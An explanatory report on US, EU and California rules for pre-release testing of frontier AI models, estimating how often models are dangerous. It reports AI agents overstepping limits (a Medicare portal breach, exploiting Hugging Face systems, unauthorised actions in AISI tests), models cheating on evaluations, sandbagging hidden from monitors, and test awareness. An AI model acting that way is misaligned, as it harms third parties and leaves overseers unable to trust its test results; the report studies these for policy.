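No US law requires a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, to pass a government test before release. If the government does nothing, the developer can release the model, whereas a new drug, pesticide or airliner stays off the market. Yet in 2026 federal officials tested models before release, caused one company to withdraw two of them and asked another to hold back a launch.

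### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main federal tester of frontier AI models. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

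By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions can show what a model is able to do, but not how dangerous the product will be with its safeguards in place.

CAISI cannot compel a test or block a release, so it lacks both of the powers that approval regulation requires under Carpenter and Ezell's definition. The public also learns less from the tests than it used to. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order.

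### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which required agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The order made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". It also required agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days of early access to those models.

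In the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", and public release could come later. The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

This purpose makes it hard to infer a failure rate from the order. Giving defenders time to patch weaknesses before attackers find them is useful even if every covered model is dangerous in the wrong hands. If officials wanted the time only to separate dangerous models from safe ones, they would have to expect some of each.

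The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. Its letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* recounts. The company presumably had no quick way to block only foreign users. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

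Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, citing its evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. For 18 days, the two models had been under the same default as drugs, which cannot be sold until a regulator approves them.

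On June 26, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners it had told the government about. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, since a company that has just seen the government force a rival's product off the market will hesitate to refuse a request. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of authority from Congress. "Licensing" is a fair description of the government's influence over those two launches, but a normal licensing system also has a published standard that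 applicants can try to meet.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. The tests and the threshold for coverage are classified, but the framework itself isn't. An official told The Next Web that this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Leaving them out is hard to justify by the harm a mistake would do, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already copied. It makes more sense if open models are too far behind the best closed ones to be dangerous.

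A secret framework may also attract fewer volunteers. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies outside the briefings would not opt in because they knew too little about it. Nolan (2026) described critics' fear that Washington was quietly deciding who gets a head start. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

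### The Joint Commitment

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, outside audits, and reviews by an independent board committee. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a means of enforcing it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

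The first deadlines came from a meeting on December 3. Each company agreed to form a monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to hold a board committee review by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. No one has said what audit result, if any, would stop a release.

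Trump told reporters that he believed frontier models would be used for good, and "when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them". This implies that he expected few failures and was confident of catching the culprits afterwards, though he gave no failure rate.

More rules may follow. The White House task force that set the deadlines adopted its charter on October 15, with 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

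### Inferring a failure rate for AI rules

A failure here is a dangerous model, one that crosses a stated threshold of harm or capability with stated safeguards in place. None of the rules comes with an estimate of how many models are dangerous, so the rates below are inferred from made-up figures.

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does as much harm as delaying a sound one for 1,000 months. A one-month test catches half of dangerous models, while a licensing review takes a year and catches 90%. Neither flags sound models by mistake, and developers fix whatever a review catches. If *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, the average cost per model, in months of delay, is:

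- no review: 1,000 × *p*
- one-month test: 1 + 500 × *p*
- licensing review: 12 + 100 × *p*

The option with the smallest loss is release without review when *p* is below 0.2%, the one-month test when *p* is between 0.2% and about 2.8%, and licensing when *p* is higher. These cut-offs shift if a dangerous release does more or less harm.

| Harm from releasing a dangerous model | No review is best | One-month test is best | Licensing is best |
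|---|---|---|---|
| 100 months of delay | Below 2% | 2% to 28% | Above 28% |
| 1,000 months | Below 0.2% | 0.2% to 2.8% | Above 2.8% |
| 10,000 months | Below 0.02% | 0.02% to 0.28% | Above 0.28% |

At a failure rate of 1%, each row favours a different rule. The inferences below use the middle row.

The June letter to Anthropic concerned two models, so it implies odds for those models rather than a base rate. An 18-day withdrawal delays use by 0.6 months. If the withdrawal let Anthropic and the government remove half the danger, it was worthwhile as long as each model had more than about a 0.12% chance of being dangerous.

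### Two bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would leave models on the market by default and make the government justify any order to stop one. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The duties it places on developers increase with their size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any that has trained, or begun to train, a covered model | Publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time of release, and report serious incidents |
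| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Also retain a government-licensed verifier to assess its safeguards continuously |

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and to which a model materially contributes in one of several listed ways. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only on a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would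 have to justify the order.

A default like this is better than adding a one-month test only if the failure rate is below 0.2%, unless emergency orders arrive in time to prevent much of the harm. If orders prevented a tenth of it, that threshold would rise only to 0.25%. If they prevented half, relying on them would be better than the test at any failure rate, because they would prevent as much harm as the test without delaying sound models. The case for the bill therefore depends heavily on whether verifiers would notice danger before it caused harm.

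Verifiers would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This rule is close to the one used for other products, and it sets no limit on the risk. A model expected to bring $10 billion in benefits could have a 9% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster and still pass.

The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent a repeat of the June letter, though the Commerce Department could argue that diversion to foreign users is a separate reason to restrict a model.

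The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. Developers that released a covered model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

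A model would stay off the market until its developer submitted it to the tests, but it would not have to pass them, because the bill gives the department no general power to refuse a model on the results. The bill therefore has only one of the two features that define approval regulation. With the made-up figures above, mandatory testing suits a failure rate between 0.2% and 2.8%, provided that developers act on the results.

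The senators' bill may also make sense for someone with no idea of the failure rate, because Congress would learn more about the rate before choosing a default. The programme is partly meant to collect data on how likely tested systems are to cause serious incidents. The department would use the results to recommend permanent rules, possibly including licensing.

### California and the European Union

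California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but no approval. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but has to prove it. If nobody acts, the model goes on sale. That default is sensible if the failure rate is below 0.2% or if publicity alone makes developers much more careful. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules of this kind.

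The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. All providers must document their models, with some exemptions for open ones. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models, including open ones, must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

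The EU splits the burden of proof between providers and the Commission. A provider that thinks its large model poses no systemic risk has to persuade the Commission of that. But a provider that meets its duties can release the model without waiting for approval, and the Commission has to act if it wants the model restricted or withdrawn. If company tests work as well as the one-month test in the example, this arrangement also suits a failure rate of 0.2% to 2.8%. If companies test their own products less strictly than an outsider would, the tests catch fewer dangerous models.

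A compute threshold can fail to cover dangerous models altogether. If a developer finds a way to get the same capability from half the computing, a model that would have needed 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations falls below the threshold in California and in both bills, though it stays well above the European one. The secret US framework avoids this problem by measuring capability directly, but a company can't tell from published rules whether its model is covered.

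### Proposals for licensing

Some researchers want AI developers, like drug companies, to have to show that their products are safe before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, proposes approval gates for this, drawing on the FDA's treatment of high-risk medical devices. Regulators would have enough access to examine the developer's evidence themselves, with help from independent evaluators, and would monitor the model after release. Industry fees would help pay for this oversight.

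Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) would apply approval regulation only to the largest AI projects, with one gate before large-scale training and another before release. No finished model exists to test at the first gate, so the regulator has to rely on the developer's plans and the record of earlier models. An assumed failure rate would matter most at this gate. Salvador also lists five challenges: keeping developers from releasing models without permission, defining when a model is ready, making experiments on models reliable, giving safe models a way to skip the process, and avoiding excessive overhead.

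Under the middle-row assumptions, a year-long licensing review is worthwhile only if more than 2.8% of models are dangerous. If licensing took only three months and still caught 90% of dangerous models, it would beat the one-month test whenever more than 0.5% of models were dangerous.

The next table compares the rules. The last column contains inferences from the made-up figures, not estimates by the people who wrote the rules.

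| Rule | Models covered | If nobody acts | Who has to show what | Failure rate that would make it sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Those that signatories submit | Released | Nobody | 0.2% to 2.8% |
| Executive Order 14409 | Those above a secret threshold; open models reportedly excluded | Released | Nobody | 0.2% to 2.8% for screening; any rate for giving defenders a head start |
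| June 12 letter | Two Anthropic models | No foreign access | Anthropic, to get a licence | Above about 0.12% for each model |
| Joint Commitment | Those of six companies | Released | Nobody | Below 0.2% |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Released | Government, that an order is justified | Below 0.2%, or higher if orders come in time |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Above 10²⁶ operations | Not released | Developer, that it took part in testing | 0.2% to 2.8% |
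| SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Released | State, that the developer broke the rules | Below 0.2% |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Released | Developer, that it tested and reduced risks; Commission, that restrictions are needed | 0.2% to 2.8% |
| Licensing proposals | The largest or riskiest | Not released | Developer, that the model is safe | Above 2.8% |

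Lawmakers may pass a lenient rule because they doubt that any available test works, or because they could not pass a stricter one, rather than because they believe few models are dangerous.

### Who should bear the burden

As with other products, the main argument for putting the burden on developers is that they know the most about their models and the burden would give them a reason to test. They also profit from release, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. When models can be sold without prior approval, a developer that avoids looking for a danger has no damaging findings to disclose.

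The argument is weaker if no evidence could satisfy the regulator. Doctors and regulators broadly agree on how to interpret a drug trial, but two of Salvador's five obstacles are the lack of agreement on what an AI model must show and on how to test it reliably. Without that agreement, a duty to prove safety could become either a ban on every new model or a formality.

Critics of licensing also worry about how officials would use the power. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly give a political party early access, or hold back one company's model while releasing a competitor's. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argues that the secret framework conflicts with the rule of law and could become as prescriptive as licensing. These are good reasons for published standards and a right of appeal, but they don't rule out a strict default, since the FDA combines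 one with both.

The case for voluntary testing is partly practical. Companies have given CAISI unreleased models and versions without safeguards, and might share less with an agency that could use the results to refuse approval. Voluntary agreements are also easier than statutes to change as the technology develops, and they avoid delaying sound models. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the September pledge as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions unanswered.

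The weakness of voluntary testing is that companies choose which models to submit. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models in a year and submit 18. If the other two are no more dangerous than average, even perfectly accurate tests would miss a tenth of the dangerous models. If developers hold back the models that worry them most, the tests could miss most of the dangerous ones. The threat of export controls may discourage developers from doing this, but relying on that threat makes the programme less voluntary.

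The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a frontier developer's proposal for regulation, points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government assessor could do the testing faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors. The institute thinks the hardest part of the proposal is liability for severe harm. Liability is meant to give the other duties force, but the developer states it only as a principle. It usually leaves the burden of proof with the people who were harmed, and it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. A developer worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage would leave at least nine-tenths of it uncompensated.

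## What is known about how many AI models are dangerous

Nobody publishes a failure rate for frontier AI models. The closest substitute is the risk ratings that developers give their own models, usually in a system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards. Based on these ratings, the share of dangerous models ranges from zero to about 90%, depending on the definition of "dangerous".

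### Nine OpenAI models, counted three ways

OpenAI rates its models in three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The last is the ability to speed up AI research, and is the closest of the three to a measure of autonomy. Since April 2025 each category has had two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

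The table shows the strongest general-purpose model from each of nine OpenAI launches, so the denominator is nine.

| Launch | Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High | Below High | Below High |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | High | Below High | Below High |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | High | Below High | Below High |
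| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | High | High | Below High |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | High | High | Below High |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High | Critical | Below High |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical | High |

More specialised products reached some levels slightly earlier. OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and its first in cybersecurity to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Counting companion models would also change the totals. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Sol alongside GPT-6.2 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Sol is also Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but below High in self-improvement.

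The same nine models give very different failure rates under different definitions. The last row uses the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe.

| What makes a model dangerous | Models out of nine | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High or Critical in any category, ignoring safeguards | 8 | 89% |
| Critical in any category, ignoring safeguards | 2 | 22% |
| High or Critical, with safeguards that OpenAI considers inadequate | 0 | 0% |
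| Contributed after release to an incident with 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | None known | 0% |

The zero in the third row was nearly inevitable. OpenAI's leadership decides before launch whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, so a model whose safeguards it judged insufficient would not be on the list.

In the earlier made-up example comparing AI rules, licensing was best if more than 2.8% of models were dangerous, and no review was best below 0.2%. Someone could therefore use these nine models to argue for either policy, depending on how they define a failure. But the harm assumed from a false approval has to match that definition. A model rated High in biology may do little harm if its safeguards hold, so it would be a mistake to combine the 89% rate with the harm from a catastrophe.

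The safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra differed enough between variants that a tester could have called the same model dangerous or safe depending on which one OpenAI provided. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested several variants for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One early variant had OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, so only the model's own training could make it refuse a dangerous request. It rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused the task throughout.

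Even a measured refusal rate doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% isn't the share of users who get harmful help, because ordinary users don't write such prompts and the released product has further safeguards. There is also no agreed refusal rate at which a model with Critical abilities stops being dangerous.

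Adding other developers would mean combining different scales. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. It released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without those safeguards. Before GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI likewise said it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity, and by launch it had concluded that the model deserved one. Being unable to rule out a capability is a weaker finding than concluding that the model has it, so a count that treats both as failures partly measures how cautious the developers are.

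### How fast the rate moves

None of the table's four models from 2025 was High in cybersecurity, but all five from 2026 were High or Critical. An official who wrote a rule in December 2025 using that year's rate would have expected no such models in 2026.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show a similar jump. AISI builds simulated company networks and directs models to break into them. One, "The Last Ones", represents a small company with weak defences. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

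AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing and building it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
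| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports both the GPT-5.5 result and the later Mythos result. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run on Zero Energy, but that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it.

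GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to break into Zero Energy, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, which are on in public use, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance with them on. The simulation also had no security team watching for intruders, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An attack typically took 15 hours, during which a real company might notice and stop it.

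These results are therefore poor evidence of how often a released model could break into a real company, but better evidence of how quickly the models improved. GPT-5.6 Sol also had its safeguards off and faced no defenders, and it never succeeded. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 in late June and launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. In about ten weeks, the success rate of its best released model on this network rose from zero to 100%.

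AISI also tracks the longest cyber tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long each task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If models can reliably complete two-hour tasks and the danger threshold is 16 hours, they would reach it after three doublings, which would take two years at the older estimate and about 14 months at the newer one.

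Open models make the count of models that are dangerous with safeguards in place particularly unstable, because users can remove the safeguards. AISI found that two recent open models had cyber abilities similar to those of closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If it stays at 4 to 7 months, an open model matching GPT-6 Astra would arrive between January and April 2027. However, AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

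### What incidents can and can't show

Incidents seem to avoid the problems with tests, since they show what models actually did. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026), so anyone counting incidents in July or August would have missed it. The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

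One model can cause several incidents, so a count of 19 cases doesn't show how many models are dangerous. The count also depends on how hard companies look for incidents and how many they publish. Suppose one company's agents misbehave 100 times, and it notices 20 cases and publishes 19. Another company's agents misbehave 500 times, and it notices 50 and publishes none. The public record would make the first company look more dangerous, although its agents misbehaved a fifth as many times.

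Published cases also leave out many kinds of harm. A criminal who uses a model to write malware has no reason to report it, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved or which model was used. Most of OpenAI's published cases date from May or June, which could mean that its agents behaved better afterwards or that later cases had not yet been discovered.

A rate also needs a denominator, and the number of models is a poor one for incidents because a popular model might handle a million times as many tasks as an obscure one. Nineteen incidents would be one per million tasks if the agents attempted 19 million, but one per billion if they attempted 19 billion. Nobody can tell which is closer without knowing how many tasks they attempted. OpenAI has published a comparison of two models on the same tasks. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received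 about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That result doesn't provide an estimate of how many models are dangerous.

Some incidents happen before release. An OpenAI model earlier than GPT-6 Astra exploited systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI responded by tightening its controls on training and testing. During a routine AISI cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A count of harm after release would omit such incidents, and a review just before release would come too late to prevent them.

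### Dangerous abilities that tests miss

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the testers may have given the model too little time, poor tools or badly written instructions. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound on what its models can do. When Claude Mythos Preview attacked The Last Ones, its performance was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). AISI has since found that raising such limits changes the measured ability of models and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving.

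Refusals can also hide an ability. On one OpenAI biology test of 60 multiple-choice questions, a score of 80% is a warning sign. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% (38 correct answers), but the score rose to 90% (54) when OpenAI counted as correct the responses in which the model had declined to answer fully. Its true ability probably lies in between. On three of four such tests, the adjusted score exceeded the warning level, and OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution.

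Different testers can reach different conclusions about the same model. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any at the top "Elite" level. The firm saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts saw Astra develop working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

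Differences in testing effort may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI used its highest reasoning setting, gave the model web access and let it run up to 64 assistant agents at once. The attack on the browser's official release took 41 hours, including 29 on a version that turned out to lack some protections. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access. Someone who saw only Irregular's results could reasonably have rated the model below Critical.

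### Alarms that didn't come true

Tests can also exaggerate danger. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI thinks the model may have seen some of the answers in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test using flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the improvement was real, though the perfect score may have been inflated.

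Models also sometimes find shortcuts. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI retired a biology test partly because some intermediate versions of its model had inferred from a variable name that each question had only one right answer.

The best-known false alarm came in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. It released smaller versions first and the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was very weak by current standards. The caution may still have been reasonable, since nobody knew beforehand how people would use the model.

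False alarms are harder to identify when the developer acts on them. No known biological attack has resulted from the models that OpenAI has rated High since 2025. That could mean the models were never as dangerous as feared, that the safeguards worked, or that few people tried. Drug regulators face a similar problem, because a drug they reject never reaches enough patients to show whether they were wrong.

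These errors affect any failure rate estimated from the ratings. Two of the nine models, or 22%, were rated Critical. If the tests caught only 60% of truly Critical models, with no false alarms, the true rate would be about 37%. If they caught every truly Critical model but wrongly flagged 10% of the others, the true rate would be about 14%. Nobody has measured either error rate, because there is no independent record of which models were truly dangerous.

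### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it realises that someone is testing it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical commentary on the model's system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He argues that similar safety scores on successive models are therefore a bad sign, because the scores should become more misleading over time. Awareness alone doesn't show that the scores are becoming more misleading, since a model might recognise a test and still behave as it normally would. But it does make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

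A related worry is that a model could deliberately do badly to appear less capable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could often hide this from its monitors when told to.

Behaviour also varies with the instructions. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised action in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions explicitly barred it from using the internet, the rate fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). With 20 runs, a tester would have a 92% chance of seeing the problem at least once under the looser instructions, but only about an 8% chance under the stricter ones. Whether the model passes could therefore depend on a single sentence that some users will leave out of their instructions.

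### Results that stay secret

The US government may have better evidence than the public does, because its testing centre, CAISI, has completed more than 40 evaluations. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that the centre's earlier work with Anthropic revealed ways around the company's safeguards, which Anthropic then fixed. But the centre has not published how many of the models it tested were dangerous.

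The rate would be 5% if CAISI had found a dangerous model in two of 40 evaluations, and 50% if it had done so in 20 of them. Either figure would be a rate per evaluation, since CAISI may have tested some models more than once, and would cover only the models that developers submitted or the centre chose. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It publishes more of its results than CAISI, but it doesn't give an overall share of dangerous models either.

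A detailed report on how a model broke into a system could help attackers, and companies might share less if they expected publicity. However, the centre could publish the number of models tested and the number that crossed each threshold without revealing how any attack worked.

### Ten releases are not ten independent trials

To estimate a failure rate from past products, an analyst needs a reference class, the group of products used to calculate the rate. Among the more than two million AI models hosted on Hugging Face, the share that are dangerous is close to zero, but most of these models are small or specialised, so that rate is a poor guide to the next frontier model. OpenAI's last two flagship models were both rated Critical in cybersecurity, a rate of 100%, but two models are too few to support a confident estimate.

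Models in the same family also share training data, methods and safeguards, so a flaw in one is likely to appear in the others. Several products can run on a single model. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, launched on GPT-6 Astra, so finding the same flaw in the agents and the model would count as one discovery.

Ten safe releases in a row are much weaker evidence of a low failure rate when the models are closely related. If each release has a 10% chance of being dangerous and the releases are independent, the chance that all ten are safe is 35%. If the models are so closely related that either all are dangerous or none is, the chance is 90%.

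Statisticians can express this as an effective number of trials:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of releases and *r* is the correlation between any two results, from 0 for independent models to 1 for models that always pass or fail together. Ten releases carry about as much information as 5.3 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and about as much as 1.8 if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation for frontier models, but 0.5 seems more plausible than 0.1 for successive versions from one company.

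Using models from different companies helps, though perhaps less than hoped. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees cyber skills as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming and autonomy. Since all the leading developers are pursuing those improvements, their models may cross the same threshold within months of one another. Anthropic's and OpenAI's first successes on The Last Ones came within weeks of each other. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports that AISI does not consider the recent gains limited to one model family. Safeguards may vary more between companies than abilities do, because each company designs its own.

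Versions with the same name can also differ. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as often as the April version and broke into a simulated industrial control system that the April version had failed to breach. Each version had only ten runs at The Last Ones, so some of the improvement there could be luck. Still, counting both versions as one model would hide a difference that matters to a regulator, although their results are not independent evidence.

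The previous model is usually a better guide to a new model's abilities than the average of all past models. In the table of OpenAI ratings, no model was rated lower than the one before it in any category. The two models rated Critical in cybersecurity were the most recent of the nine, so 22% would be too low an estimate of the chance that the next flagship will be Critical.

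## Setting AI testing rules when the failure rate is unknown and changing

Suppose testers examine 40 frontier models and find none dangerous. If the models are independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7.2%, at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for failure-free flight hours.

### How many clean models it takes

At 95% confidence, the highest rate consistent with *n* clean models is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Two rates in the table are cut-offs from the earlier made-up comparison of AI rules, where licensing was best above 2.8% and no review was best below 0.2%.

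| Clean models | Highest rate consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
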